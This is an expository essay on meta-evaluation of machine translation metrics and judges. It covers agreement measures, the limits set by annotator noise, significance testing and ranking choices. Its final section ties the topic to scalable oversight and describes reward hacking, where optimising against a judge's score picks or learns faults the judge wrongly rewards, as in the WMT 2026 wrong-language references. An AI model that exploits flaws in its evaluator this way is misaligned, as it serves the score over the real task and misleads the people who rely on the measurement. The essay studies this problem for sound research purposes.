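Verification rules exist for only a few thousand texts. For other texts, researchers test a judge by comparing its scores with annotators' scores, which they treat as correct. That was reasonable when metrics were crude, but a strong judge may now be more accurate than the annotators it is compared with.

### How researchers grade a judge

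Researchers test a judge through meta-evaluation. Human annotators and the judge score the same translations, and the researchers measure how well the two sets of scores agree, on whole systems and on single segments.

For systems, the simplest measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that the judge and the annotators put in the same order. Five systems make ten pairs, so agreement on nine of them gives 0.9. This measure counts a reversed pair as a full mistake even if the two systems are practically tied. Soft pairwise accuracy, which WMT now uses, also takes confidence into account. For each pair of systems, a significance test on the annotators' scores gives a p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would give system A such a lead if it were no better than system B. The same test on the judge's scores gives a second p-value, and the pair earns

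1 − |*p*(annotators) − *p*(judge)|

If the annotators' p-value is 0.48 and the judge's is 0.52, they rank the pair in opposite orders, but the pair still scores 0.96 because neither found a real difference. If the p-values are 0.02 and 0.45, the annotators and the judge both favour A, but the pair scores only 0.57 because the annotators found a clear lead and the judge found almost none.

Lavie and colleagues computed both ordinary and soft pairwise accuracy for the 2025 contest. No scorer's result differed by more than 0.033 between the two, but soft pairwise accuracy separated the scorers into 20 significantly different groups, compared with ten for ordinary pairwise accuracy.

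WMT's 2025 segment-level measure compares only translations of the same text, because comparing translations of different texts would reward a program that merely recognised which texts are hard to translate.

Ties complicate the comparison. Annotators often give two translations the same score, while a metric that outputs 0.8412 and 0.8409 almost never does. The 2025 measure therefore treats a metric's scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold, which it sets separately for each metric. It then counts

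accuracy = (pairs in the same order + pairs tied by both) / all pairs

A program that sees only the source text gives every translation of that text the same score, so it is right only when the annotators also rated two translations as tied. Lavie and colleagues included such a program as a check, and it scored 0.193, which means the annotators had tied about 19% of the pairs.

Neither accuracy measure for segments accounts for the size of a difference. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) addresses this by correlating the judge's score differences with the annotators', a measure WMT adopted for segments in 2026. Suppose the annotators' scores for three pairs of translations differ by +40, +2 and −1 points, and the judge's differ by +35, −1 and +2. The judge orders only one pair correctly, but the correlation is 0.99 because both mistakes are tiny. The measure is therefore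 more suitable for a developer who wants to catch bad translations than for one who is comparing two excellent systems.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, grade metrics by how much human annotation they save. People score some segments, a metric scores all of them, and a formula uses the human scores to correct the metric's bias. The saving is roughly the squared correlation between human and metric score differences, averaged over pairs of systems. With a saving of 0.4, an evaluator could reach the same precision with about 40% fewer annotated segments. Because the method corrects the metric only towards the annotators' scores, it does not remove mistakes that annotators make consistently.

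All these measures also depend on which translations the judge scores. Kanojia and colleagues found that three metrics' correlations with human scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.55 across language pairs. When they kept only annotators' favorite translation of each paragraph, the correlation was still 0.50 for MetricX, but 0.17 for xCOMET and 0.07 for CometKiwi. A metric that does respectably on translations of mixed quality may therefore be of little use for comparing the best ones.

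### The limit that annotators set

Suppose annotators pick the better of two translations with probability *a*, a judge picks it with probability *j*, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *aj* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *j*)

If annotators are right 75% of the time, a second annotator of the same skill agrees with them in 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of cases. When mistakes are not independent, the formula becomes

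agreement = *a* + *j* − 1 + 2*b*

where *b* is the share of cases that both get wrong. Some results for annotators who are right 75% of the time:

| Judge | How often it is right | Agreement with annotators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second annotator, independent mistakes | 75% | 62.5% |
| Better judge, independent mistakes | 90% | 70% |
| Perfect judge | 100% | 75% |
| Judge that shares half its mistakes with the annotators | 75% | 75% |
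| Judge that copies the annotators | 75% | 100% |

If annotators are right 75% of the time, a perfect judge agrees with them only 75% of the time, because it disagrees whenever they are wrong. A judge can score higher only by repeating some of their mistakes. A score of exactly 75% could come from a perfect judge or from one that is no more accurate than the annotators and repeats half of their errors. Developers who select judges by agreement alone will reject a perfect judge in favor of one that scores higher by repeating more of the annotators' errors.

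Noisy annotators also make it harder to tell good judges apart. If the judge and the annotators make mistakes independently, raising the judge's accuracy by 10 points raises its agreement with them by 10 × (2*a* − 1) points, where *a* is the annotators' accuracy. That is 5 points if annotators are right 75% of the time, but only 2 if they are right 60% of the time.

If mistakes really are independent, two annotators and a judge are enough to estimate everyone's accuracy without knowing any correct answers. Write *E* for twice an agreement rate minus 1. The judge's accuracy is then

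*j* = ½ + ½ √(*E*(judge, annotator 1) × *E*(judge, annotator 2) / *E*(annotator 1, annotator 2))

The better judge in the table agrees with each annotator 70% of the time, the annotators agree with each other 62.5% of the time, and the formula correctly gives the judge's accuracy as 90%. But if a judge is 75% accurate and shares half its mistakes with each annotator, it agrees with each of them 75% of the time. The annotators still agree with each other 62.5% of the time, and the formula gives the judge's accuracy as 100%. So a judge that agrees with an annotator more often than a second annotator does may be more accurate, or may just make the same mistakes.

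People and models are likely to make some of the same mistakes even without copying, because both do worse on hard texts. Training a metric on past annotators' scores can add more shared mistakes.

The limit is less serious when the goal is to rank systems. Suppose system A's translation is better in 60% of segments. Annotators who are right 75% of the time will prefer A's translation in 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 55% of segments. A's lead is smaller but can still be detected with enough segments, provided the annotators' mistakes don't favour either system. If they consistently mark down free translations and A translates more freely, they can rank A below the weaker system, and adding segments will make that wrong ranking look more certain.

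### Ranking people alongside metrics

*Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (Proietti, Perrella and Navigli, 2025) ranks human annotators alongside metrics. It uses seven WMT test sets from 2020 to 2024, covering four language directions, in which several people had annotated the same translations. It treats one set of MQM annotations as correct and ranks the other annotation sets and the metrics by how well they match it. Because people tend to agree with themselves, it keeps only segments for which no annotator contributed to more than one annotation set. This leaves between 145 and 1,065 segments per test set.

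The table shows soft pairwise accuracy for systems and tie-adjusted accuracy for segments, both in percent. "Human" is the best of the competing human annotations.

| Test set | Systems: human | Systems: leading metric | Segments: human | Segments: leading metric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 English–German | 96.5 | 86.8 | 58.9 | 51.7 |
| 2020 Chinese–English | 92.1 | 72.6 | 55.7 | 50.7 |
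| 2022 English–German | 94.5 | 94.9 | 61.1 | 59.3 |
| 2022 English–Chinese | 87.2 | 87.7 | 47.6 | 48.4 |
| 2023 English–German | 93.5 | 94.5 | 58.4 | 62.5 |
| 2023 Chinese–English | 95.5 | 93.2 | 52.9 | 54.6 |
| 2024 English–Spanish | 80.1 | 86.1 | 63.8 | 69.2 |

For judging systems, the best human annotations ranked above every metric in both 2020 tests, shared the top cluster with metrics in the next four tests, and fell below the top cluster in the Spanish test. For judging individual segments, they ranked above every metric in three tests and below at least one metric in the other four. Other human annotations did much worse. In the 2022 English–German test, people who gave a quick score from 0 to 100 matched the MQM ranking of systems less well (66.6) than chrF did (73.1).

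Proietti and colleagues warn against concluding that metrics have reached human parity in evaluation. The tie-adjusted measure tends to favour continuous scores over the limited set of values that people use. Some of the annotations may be poor, since most of the human annotations in the 2023 German test shared a cluster with simple metrics such as BLEU, though that test had only 145 segments. The Spanish texts may have been too easy, because a metric that saw only the translation matched the human annotations on systems and beat them on segments. The Spanish annotators may also have lost points for using a different method, because they used ESA while the correct answers came from MQM.

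The researchers' most serious doubt is that a metric may rank higher only because it learned the habits of the annotators whose work counted as correct. They cite one metric whose developers tuned it to those annotators and got exceptionally high agreement. But this can't be the whole explanation, because GEMBA-MQM was not trained on annotators' scores, yet it shared the top cluster with people for ranking systems in both 2023 tests. On German segments it scored 58.5, against 58.4 for the best human annotations. It could still miss the same errors as people for other reasons. Changing which annotations counted as correct did not change the overall finding.

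In the closest later replication, Almaghout and colleagues found a weaker result for language models. They used Krippendorff's α to measure how closely four models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with the annotators. The measure is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for systematic disagreement. It compares the scores themselves, so a judge that is stricter than the annotators gets a lower α even if it ranks the translations in the same order.

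The researchers made 44 comparisons on WMT's 2025 data, each for one language pair and kind of text. Gemini agreed with annotators significantly better than the annotators agreed with each other in eight comparisons and significantly worse in 20. The other three models did worse. But in the researchers' own collection of web texts, for language pairs that did not include English, three of the four models agreed with annotators better than annotators agreed with each other, because agreement among the annotators was unusually low. Nearly all the α values, for people and models, were below 0.667, a common minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. The researchers therefore advise against replacing people based on such results.

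When models and annotators disagree, the models can be the ones at fault, as they were for Egyptian Arabic. About 60% of the translations were in the wrong variety of Arabic. Annotators consistently rejected these and agreed closely with each other (α above 0.90). The models gave them high scores despite an explicit instruction to give 0, so α between the models and the annotators was negative.

The two studies are hard to compare because they used different measures and mostly different judges. None of the four models that Almaghout and colleagues tested is among the strongest judges of late 2026. Together, the studies suggest that judges match ordinary annotators in some settings, but agreement scores alone can't show whether judges have surpassed them.

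### More accurate annotators, fewer items

The most direct remedy is to make the human labels more reliable. If three annotators who are each right 75% of the time vote independently, the majority is right 84% of the time. With five, it is right 90% of the time. Voting doesn't help with mistakes that annotators all tend to make, such as overlooking that the nurses in the men's record example are men.

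Experts can catch some of those, and they also allow the test to be smaller. The number of items needed to tell two judges apart is roughly proportional to 1/(2*a* − 1)². Annotators who are right 90% of the time need only about 40% as many items as those who are right 75% of the time. If precision is the only consideration, they are worth up to two and a half times the price per item.

Riley and colleagues suggest using a second human pass over existing annotations to build test sets for metrics, especially metrics that mark error spans. Their evidence covers only news texts and professional translators experienced in MQM.

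Better annotators raise the limit on agreement but don't remove it. An evaluator should therefore report the judge's result alongside how often two experts agree with each other.

### Planted errors

Planting an error in a translation creates a test with a known answer, so nobody has to trust an annotator's verdict. The evaluator takes a translation that experts have confirmed is correct, introduces an error, and checks whether the judge scores the damaged version lower. In the train notice, the evaluator could change "cancelled" to "delayed". The test should also include harmless changes, such as replacing "cancelled" with "will not run", because a judge that penalises every change would otherwise get a perfect score.

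Annotators can take the same test, without being told which texts contain planted errors. People and the judge are then scored against the same answers. If a judge catches 90 of 100 planted errors, its true detection rate for errors of that kind is probably between 83% and 94%. If annotators catch 70, the judge is clearly better at finding these errors.

Testing metrics on translations of known quality can also expose faults that checking agreement within one language would miss. *XQ-MEval* (2026) tested nine metrics on artificial translations of controlled quality and found that the metrics gave comparable translations different scores in different languages. A system's average score over several languages can therefore be misleading, even if the metric ranks systems well within each language.

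Planted errors may not resemble real ones. A random wrong name is easier to spot than a fluent misreading of an idiom, which a strong system is more likely to produce. Evaluators can make planted errors more realistic by using ones that experts have found in other systems' output. Lavie and colleagues' contest included test sets that research teams had designed to expose particular weaknesses in judges and metrics. The judges and metrics still had several, including gender bias and a tendency to accept fluent but irrelevant text. Passing such a test shows only that a judge can find the kinds of error the test contains.

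### Settling disagreements

When a judge and an annotator disagree about which translation is better, an expert can decide who is right. Take 1,000 comparisons, an annotator who is right 75% of the time, and a judge who is right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes:

| | Annotator right | Annotator wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge right | 675 | 225 |
| Judge wrong | 75 | 25 |

The judge and the annotator disagree on 300 of 1,000 comparisons. A reliable expert sides with the judge on 225 of these and with the annotator on 75. The difference of 150 comparisons gives the judge a 15-point lead in accuracy over the full 1,000. This calculation works even if their mistakes are not independent, because cases that both get wrong lower both accuracies equally. The expert can review a random sample of the disagreements instead of all 300.

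The expert must be more reliable than the annotator and must not know which verdict came from the machine. If the expert decides 10% of cases wrongly at random, the apparent lead falls from 15 points to 12. An expert inclined to trust the machine could produce an apparent lead where none exists. If the judge gives reasons, the expert should check them against the source, since a confident but false explanation can be persuasive.

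In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026), annotators chose the more literal of two French translations, and the researchers then reviewed cases where the annotators had disagreed. The results of the automatic measures consistently fitted a structural definition of literalness, and the researchers concluded that the measures were probably more consistent than people. But the researchers seem to have considered those results when settling the cases, which makes their review weaker evidence than a blind one. Literalness is also easier to define than quality, so the finding may not extend to judgments of quality.

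Lists of errors need the same treatment. Kanojia and colleagues found that xCOMET marked about nine times as many errors as a single annotator and rated them more severely. Some of the extra marks may be real, because a single annotator can miss most of the errors that experts find. Most could still be false, since xCOMET's error counts predicted human scores poorly. An expert could estimate how many are real by checking a random sample of the extra marks.

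### Mistakes that both make

Settling disagreements can't reveal errors that the judge and the annotator share. For example, a judge that copied the annotator would produce no disagreements to settle. An evaluator therefore also needs to check some cases where they agree.

In the table, the annotator and the judge agree on 700 comparisons and are both wrong on 25 of them, so a random sample of 200 agreements should contain about seven errors. The sample would contain about 33 errors for the judge that is right 75% of the time and shares half its mistakes with the annotator, 50 for the copier, and none for a perfect judge. An error rate well above what independent mistakes would produce shows that the annotator and the judge share blind spots, although some of these may simply come from hard texts.

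Whoever checks the sample needs an advantage that the annotator and the judge lacked, such as more time, knowledge of the subject, the original video, or a verification rule like the one against *sestra*. Otherwise, the checker may make the same mistakes.

An evaluator who suspects a particular bias can test for it. To check for a preference for literal wording, for example, experts could prepare pairs of translations they consider equally good, one literal and one free. If the judge and the annotators both score the free versions lower, they share the bias, and some of their agreement comes from it.

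## Turning judgements into a ranking

An evaluator who trusts the scores, whether they come from annotators or a judge, still has to decide how large a lead must be to count and how to average over different kinds of text before ranking the systems. Either decision can change which system ranks first.

### From scores to clusters

The simplest ranking sorts the systems by average score. A significance test then checks whether chance alone could explain a lead. The test works best on paired scores, meaning both systems' scores for the same segments, because subtracting one from the other removes most of the effect of the segment's difficulty. Suppose two systems score as follows on six segments:

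| Segment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System A | 95 | 70 | 88 | 60 | 92 | 81 | 81.0 |
| System B | 75 | 65 | 90 | 50 | 84 | 85 | 74.8 |
| A minus B | +20 | +5 | −2 | +10 | +8 | −4 | +6.2 |

For WMT 2025, Kocmi and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. It ranks the differences by size, ignoring their sign, from 1 for the smallest to 6 for the largest. The ranks of the segments that A won add up to 18, and those that B won add up to 3. If the systems were equally good, each difference would be equally likely to favour A or B, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 3 would occur about 16% of the time. WMT's threshold is 5%, so the six-point lead on these six segments is not significant.

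Pairing, or scoring both systems on the same segments, reduces the number of annotations needed. On six WMT datasets from 2022 to 2024, Gao and colleagues estimated that scoring two systems on different segments would raise the variance of the measured gap by 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset. At 181%, an evaluator would need 2.8 times as many annotations for the same precision.

WMT then gives each system a range of possible ranks. The range starts at the system's place in the list and extends up and down until it meets a system that differs significantly. A cluster is a group of systems whose ranges do not overlap with any range outside the group. The top of the 2025 Czech–Ukrainian list shows how this works:

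| System | Score | Rank range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.9 | 1–2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.1 | 1–3 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 91.8 | 2–3 |
| GemTrans | 90.2 | 4–8 |

Gemini is significantly better than Shy-hunyuan-MT, but GPT-4.1, which ranks between them, does not differ significantly from either. All three share a cluster because GPT-4.1's range overlaps with both of the others. A chain of such overlaps can put many systems in one cluster. For English–Chinese, the second cluster runs from second place (88.2 points) to eighteenth (75.7).

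A shared cluster therefore means only that the campaign could not cleanly divide the group. The systems may still differ in quality, and a larger or more careful campaign might separate them. The expert translators did this with the Russian translations that WMT's annotators had left in two clusters.

A significant difference can also be small. In English–Chinese, Algharb's lead of 0.2 points over Shy-hunyuan-MT was significant, while GemTrans and UvA-MT, a point apart, were statistically tied. The test uses the ranks of the differences, so a system that is slightly better on most segments and much worse on a few can be rated significantly better with almost no lead in average score. Some significant differences will also be false. Nineteen entries make 171 pairs, so if all 19 were equally good, a 5% threshold would still produce eight or nine false differences.

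### How many segments a comparison needs

The number of segments depends on the true gap between the systems, δ, and on how much the paired differences vary from segment to segment. If their standard deviation is σ, the evaluator needs about

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / δ)²

segments. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold. The 0.84 comes from asking for 80% power, which means that four out of five such campaigns would detect the gap. (The formula is for a test on averages, but the Wilcoxon test usually needs a similar number.)

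| True gap | Segments if σ = 20 | Segments if σ = 27 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 points | 31 | 57 |
| 5 points | 125 | 230 |
| 2 points | 780 | 1,430 |
| 1 point | 3,100 | 5,700 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many judgements. The standard deviation of 20 is only illustrative, and real data can be noisier. The confidence intervals that Kanojia and colleagues report for their machine-made references against the two kinds of human translation imply standard deviations of about 24 and 27. Their references included some bad failures, though, so the differences between two good systems may vary less.

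WMT's ESA campaigns in 2025 collected 326 to 450 annotations per system. Since annotators scored each segment twice, that is at most about 225 different segments, enough to detect a gap of roughly 4 points if σ is 20. Separating the four leading English–Italian systems, which were 0.7 points apart, would have taken about 6,400 segments. It is sensible to decide in advance what gap would matter, because a buyer who would choose the cheaper of two systems 0.7 points apart doesn't need to know which is better.

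The formula assumes that the segments are independent, but they often aren't. The 91 English social media segments in 2025 came from nine threads. If a thread's slang suits one system, that system gains on about ten segments. With *m* segments per document and a correlation of *r* between the differences within a document, the evaluator needs 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r* times as many segments as the formula gives. For ten segments per document and a correlation of 0.1, that is 1.9 times as many. Short extracts from many documents therefore allow a more precise comparison of systems than the same number of segments from a few long documents.

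### Spending more on the leaders

An evaluator who mainly wants to know which system is best can spend less on annotating the weak ones. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring every system on a few segments first, then choosing each next system to score with probability inversely proportional to its current rank. With ten systems and 1,000 further annotations, the top system would get about 340 and the last about 34, instead of 100 each. In simulations on WMT data, methods of this kind ranked the top systems more accurately for the same budget.

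The drawback is that the systems no longer have scores for the same segments. Suppose A scores 90 on an easy segment and 60 on a hard one, while B has a score only for the hard one, 65. The plain averages put A ahead, 75 to 65, although B did better on the only segment they share. To correct for this, Zouhar and colleagues model each score as

score = quality of the system + difficulty of the segment + noise

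and use the model to fill in the missing scores. A's scores show that the easy segment is worth 30 points more than the hard one, so the model predicts 95 for B on the easy segment. B's average becomes 80, ahead of A's 75.

The correction relies on a segment being equally hard for every system. Real systems often struggle with different texts, so the model can be wrong about any one score. The predicted scores also add no new evidence about B, so a significance test that treated them as real annotations would greatly overstate the certainty of its result.

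### Segments or documents

Even when every system has a full set of scores, there is more than one way to average them. WMT's 2025 ranking averaged scores over segments, and the organisers had aimed for a similar number of segments for each kind of text. The 2026 data release doesn't explain how the official scores were averaged, so Kanojia and colleagues computed the standings of the 44 entries twice, once with every segment counting equally and once averaging within each document first, so that every document counts equally.

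Averaging by documents lifts post-edited human translation from eighth place to second. It drops their own entry, the machine-made references, from thirteenth to twentieth and from 75.8 points to 67.4. The composition of the data explains the shift:

| Kind of text | Share of segments | Share of documents | Score of the machine-made references |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | 24% | 3% | 86.8 |
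| News | 28% | 8% | 82.6 |
| Social media | 28% | 22% | 68.5 |
| Speech | 20% | 66% | 63.2 |

(Education and fact-checking texts make up the remaining 1%. The scores are segment averages.)

Annotators saw each speech clip as a single segment, while one software document could contain up to 37 segments. Giving each document equal weight, rather than each segment, therefore raises the weight of speech from a fifth to two thirds. This hurts the machine-made references, which did worst on speech, and helps post-edited translation, which scored 83.4 on speech and 79.7 on everything else.

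When Kanojia and colleagues repeatedly resampled the segments, their entry ranked between eleventh and fifteenth 95% of the time. The choice of average moved it to twentieth, a fall that chance is unlikely to explain.

Neither averaging by segment nor averaging by document is correct in general. Averaging by segment gives a file of 37 button labels far more weight than a video clip, while averaging by document weights them equally. A company that subtitles videos should look only at the speech scores, and one with mixed needs should weight each kind of text by how much of it the company translates. The evaluator should choose the weights before seeing the results, because it is easy to find weights afterwards that favour a preferred system.

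### Why one number may not be enough

A single score also combines accuracy and naturalness, which readers may value differently. Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, argue that past a certain point a system can improve one only at the expense of the other. They define the two qualities as follows:

accuracy = −(average of Δ(source, reference, translation))

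naturalness = −*D*(*Q*, *R*)

Δ measures how far a translation's meaning is from that of the source, the reference or both. A COMET score with its sign reversed would work. *Q* is the distribution of the system's translations, and *R* is the distribution of texts that people originally wrote in the target language. *D* is a distance between *Q* and *R* that is zero only if they are identical. A system is perfectly natural if nobody could reliably tell a large collection of its translations from a collection of original texts. Under this definition, naturalness is a property of a system's whole output rather than of single sentences.

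The argument then has four steps:

1. A system that ignores the source and returns a random page of original English is perfectly natural and useless, so naturalness does not bring accuracy with it.
2. The most accurate possible system produces some particular distribution of texts. It is perfectly natural only if that distribution equals *R*. But *R* depends on what people write in English, and not on German sources or on anyone's choice of metric, so an exact match would be a coincidence.
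3. Now take the highest accuracy that any system can reach with at least a given level of naturalness. Raising the required level rules out some systems and adds none, so the highest accuracy can only fall or stay the same.
4. For many common distances, the resulting curve bends downwards. Close to perfect naturalness, a little more naturalness costs a lot of accuracy. At the other end, the last gains in accuracy cost a lot of naturalness.

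A system below the curve can still improve in both accuracy and naturalness, so the conflict between them hardly mattered when machine translation was poor. Flamich and colleagues illustrate the conflict with the German sentence *Meine Lehrerin ist nett*. "My teacher is nice" sounds natural but loses the information that the teacher is a woman, while "My female teacher is nice" keeps that information but sounds odd.

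The conflict depends on how the evaluator chooses *R*. If *R* were the output of the most accurate system, that system would also be perfectly natural, and the conflict would disappear. Flamich and colleagues rule this out because what counts as natural English would then depend on whether the text came from German or Japanese. This is reasonable, but it makes the definition stricter than most readers would be. English versions of Austrian railway notices mention Vienna more often than original English texts do, so even flawless translations would differ from *R* in subject matter. Choosing *R* from similar texts reduces this problem but does not remove it. The proof also does not establish how large the conflict is, though Flamich and colleagues expect it to be mild between close languages such as Spanish and Catalan.

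Their experimental evidence is weaker than their proof. In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote 1,024 German translations of each English segment from WMT 2024. The researchers then picked the candidate for each segment with the best weighted sum of accuracy (chrF or COMET) and naturalness (the probability a small language model gave the text). Varying the weights produced a falling, downward-bending curve of accuracy against naturalness, as the theory predicts. But picking the best weighted sum from a fixed pool always produces a curve of that shape unless the same candidates score highest on both measures. The experiment therefore shows little more than that the two measures rank different translations highest.

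The researchers also split WMT's 2024 MQM scores into accuracy and fluency. The two scores rose together among weaker systems but moved in opposite directions among the strongest, most clearly for English–German and Japanese–Chinese. This fits the theory, but selection could produce the same pattern. A system that trails the others on both scores won't be among the strongest, so those that are will tend to have different strengths. Unbabel's system is stronger evidence. Its developers had optimised it for COMET, and it led the automatic rankings that year. Human annotators rated it highly for accuracy but lower for fluency, and preferred other systems overall.

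Separate scores for accuracy and fluency are useful even if the conflict between them turns out to be mild. Suppose A scores 84 for accuracy and 78 for fluency, and B scores 80 and 83. A simple average puts B ahead, 81.5 to 81. If accuracy counts for 70%, as it might for contracts, A leads 82.2 to 80.9. Expert annotators found such a split in the English–Russian data, where the human translation led on fluency but not on accuracy.

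### Combining a few human scores with many automatic ones

Few evaluators can pay people to score the thousands of segments that a small gap requires. A judge can score them cheaply, but its bias does not shrink as the number of segments grows. Gao and colleagues correct that bias with a statistical method called prediction-powered inference, the one behind their measure of how much annotation a metric saves. Its estimate of A's lead over B is

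lead = *H* + λ × (*J*(rest) − *J*(sample))

*H* is A's lead in the human scores, which cover only a random sample of the segments. In the judge's scores, *J*(sample) is A's lead on that same sample and *J*(rest) is A's lead on all the other segments. The number λ sets how much weight the judge's scores get.

Suppose people score 100 of 1,000 segments and put A ahead by 3 points. The judge puts A ahead by 6 points on the same 100 segments and by 4 on the other 900. This difference suggests that the sample contains more texts that suit A, so the estimate should be lower than 3. With λ at 1, it is 3 + (4 − 6) = 1 point. With λ at 0.5, it is 2 points. The judge's scores alone, averaged over all 1,000 segments, would give 4.2 points.

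If the judge had added 10 points to each of A's scores, the leads it gave A would be 16 and 14 instead of 6 and 4, and the estimate would not change. More generally, the lead the judge gives A is the same on average in a random sample as in the rest, so the correction averages zero however biased the judge is. This fails if the evaluator has people score only the hardest segments, because the judge's bias may be different there.

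The best λ depends on how closely the judge's score differences follow the human ones, and the evaluator can estimate λ from the sample. If the two sets of differences are unrelated, λ is close to zero and the result is nearly the same as using the human scores alone. A judge that tends to prefer the worse translation can still help, because λ can be negative.

In the example, a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of differences would reduce the variance by 22.5%, as much as having people score 129 segments instead of 100. The reduction is at most the squared correlation, so a 40% reduction requires a correlation of at least 0.63. The best judge in WMT's 2026 contest had a correlation of 0.736 on score differences, which suggests a reduction of about half. But that correlation was calculated with the translations grouped differently and includes comparisons with much weaker systems, so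 the reduction for two systems of similar quality is probably smaller.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on the six WMT datasets by repeatedly drawing samples of 20 to 200 human-scored segments, plus 800 with only automatic scores. With the judge GEMBA alone, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true gap only about 30% of the time. Intervals that combined human and automatic scores contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human scores alone. MetricX narrowed them much more than BLEU did. With very small samples, the standard test gave too many false positives, and Gao and colleagues offer a permutation test for that case.

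### What a published ranking should disclose

Readers can check most of these choices only if the evaluator reports them. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* complains that major benchmarks often describe their annotators simply as experts, without giving their qualifications or training. A ranking should come with at least the following:

- the number of segments and documents of each kind, and whether every system has scores for all of them
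- who the annotators were, how long they spent on a segment, and how many people scored each one
- how the evaluator averaged the scores, and whether that decision came before the results
- the gap between neighbouring systems with a confidence interval, as well as the test, its threshold and the rule for forming clusters
- accuracy and fluency as separate scores, if annotators gave them
- for any automatic scores, which judge produced them, whether its developer also made one of the systems, and how the evaluator chose the segments that people scored

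The individual scores should be public too, so that readers can try other averages.

A result for two systems might read: "A scored 2.1 points higher than B (95% interval 0.3 to 3.9) on 480 railway notices, one segment each. Three professional translators scored both versions of every notice. A led by 4 points on accuracy and trailed slightly on fluency." A railway could use this to choose between the systems, and a publisher of novels would know to run its own test because this one covered only railway notices.

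## What translation shows about supervising stronger systems

A railway can compare two translation systems only if some person or program can tell which translations are better. This gets harder as the systems begin to outperform the people and programs that check them. AI safety researchers study the same problem as scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully assess. A supervisor here is any person or program whose judgments determine which output gets used or what a system learns from.

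Translation is convenient for studying the problem because the task is old and human judgements are plentiful. Kanojia and colleagues count 102,060 annotations and 561,481 marked errors in WMT's 2026 data alone. An organiser can also usually find a better expert to check how far the first supervisor went wrong. That check is expensive. *Beyond Prompts* estimates that one pass over 10,000 translated segments costs about $48,920 with professional experts and $6,500 with cheaper evaluators, whom the paper calls assessors.

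### When a judge's score becomes the target

Developers use judges to measure translation quality, and they also optimize for the judges' scores. In selection, a system produces several translations and the developer keeps the one with the best score. In reinforcement learning, the developer adjusts the system so that it produces high-scoring translations more often.

Random mistakes in the scores waste effort but do little other harm, because the chosen translation is still, on average, no worse than a random pick. Suppose the quality of eight candidate translations varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, and quality and scores follow bell curves. A perfect judge would pick a translation about 14 points better than average. A judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with quality would gain about 7 points, and one with a correlation of 0.1 would gain about 1.4.

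Consistent mistakes are more dangerous. Suppose 2% of candidates have a serious fault that always earns the top score. The winner among eight candidates will have the fault 15% of the time, and the winner among 26 will have it 41% of the time. Training can make this worse, because the system can learn to produce the fault every time. *RIVAL* (2025) calls this reward hacking, the standard term for exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing the intended task.

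### The machine-made references of 2026

Kanojia and colleagues faced this problem when they built references for WMT 2026. Ten of their 16 language pairs had no human reference, so they had seven models, several with more than one prompt, translate 3,277 documents. This produced up to 26 candidates per document and about 80,000 in total. They used three reference-free metrics as supervisors: MetricX, CometKiwi and xCOMET.

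Their first selection program ranked each document's candidates by MetricX and by CometKiwi, then kept the one with the best average rank. An automatic language identifier flagged 154 of the 3,277 chosen translations as in the wrong language. Nine were false alarms where the identifier mistook Indonesian for Malay. The 145 real cases included many besides the Russian texts chosen as Kazakh. Of 198 Belarusian choices, 63 were in Ukrainian or Russian, and 14 Armenian choices were in another language, nearly always Russian. Armenian and Russian use different alphabets, so the errors were not limited to similar languages.

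Looking for agreement among the candidates helped only partly. A second program took the first program's top three and kept the one that COMET scored as closest to the other two, but 87 documents were still flagged. If two of the three candidates are in Russian, each raises the other's score, so the program can still choose one of them.

The final program used MetricX for the main score and subtracted a penalty if the identifier detected the wrong language. This left no flagged documents. Without the penalty, there would have been 162, and the average MetricX score would have improved by only 0.05 on its 25-point scale. The wrong-language texts had scored only slightly better than correct ones, but that was enough for them to be chosen.

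The final references looked excellent on MetricX, with an average estimated error of 4.0. The translations that people had liked best in 2025 averaged between 4.0 and 8.3, depending on the language pair. WMT's annotators then scored the references. Where the program had kept a translation by GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, the references scored within about two points of six of the strongest systems in the contest. They trailed all six by 14 to 17 points in the roughly one-third of segments where the program had kept a translation by a weaker open model. The gap was about 24 points on speech.

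Harder documents can't explain this. Gemini's own entry averaged 82.8 on the first group of segments and 82.5 on the second. The trouble was that MetricX overrated two of the open models:

| Model | Average error estimated by MetricX, all candidates (lower is better) | Human score of the translations chosen as references |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TranslateGemma | 4.63 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.06 | 79.0 |
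| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.11 | 80.9 |
| HY-MT1.5 | 5.40 | 52.8 |
| Tower-Plus | 9.51 | 63.9 |
| Aya Expanse | 12.53 | 67.1 |
| EuroLLM | 13.03 | 62.6 |

The human scores cover different documents for each model, so small differences mean little. But TranslateGemma had the best average MetricX score, while its human score was about 25 points below those of GPT-5.5 and Gemini. Kanojia and colleagues warn that developers may have tuned some of the candidate models on the same family of metrics. If so, related metrics had already influenced the translations MetricX scored, but the data don't establish that this happened.

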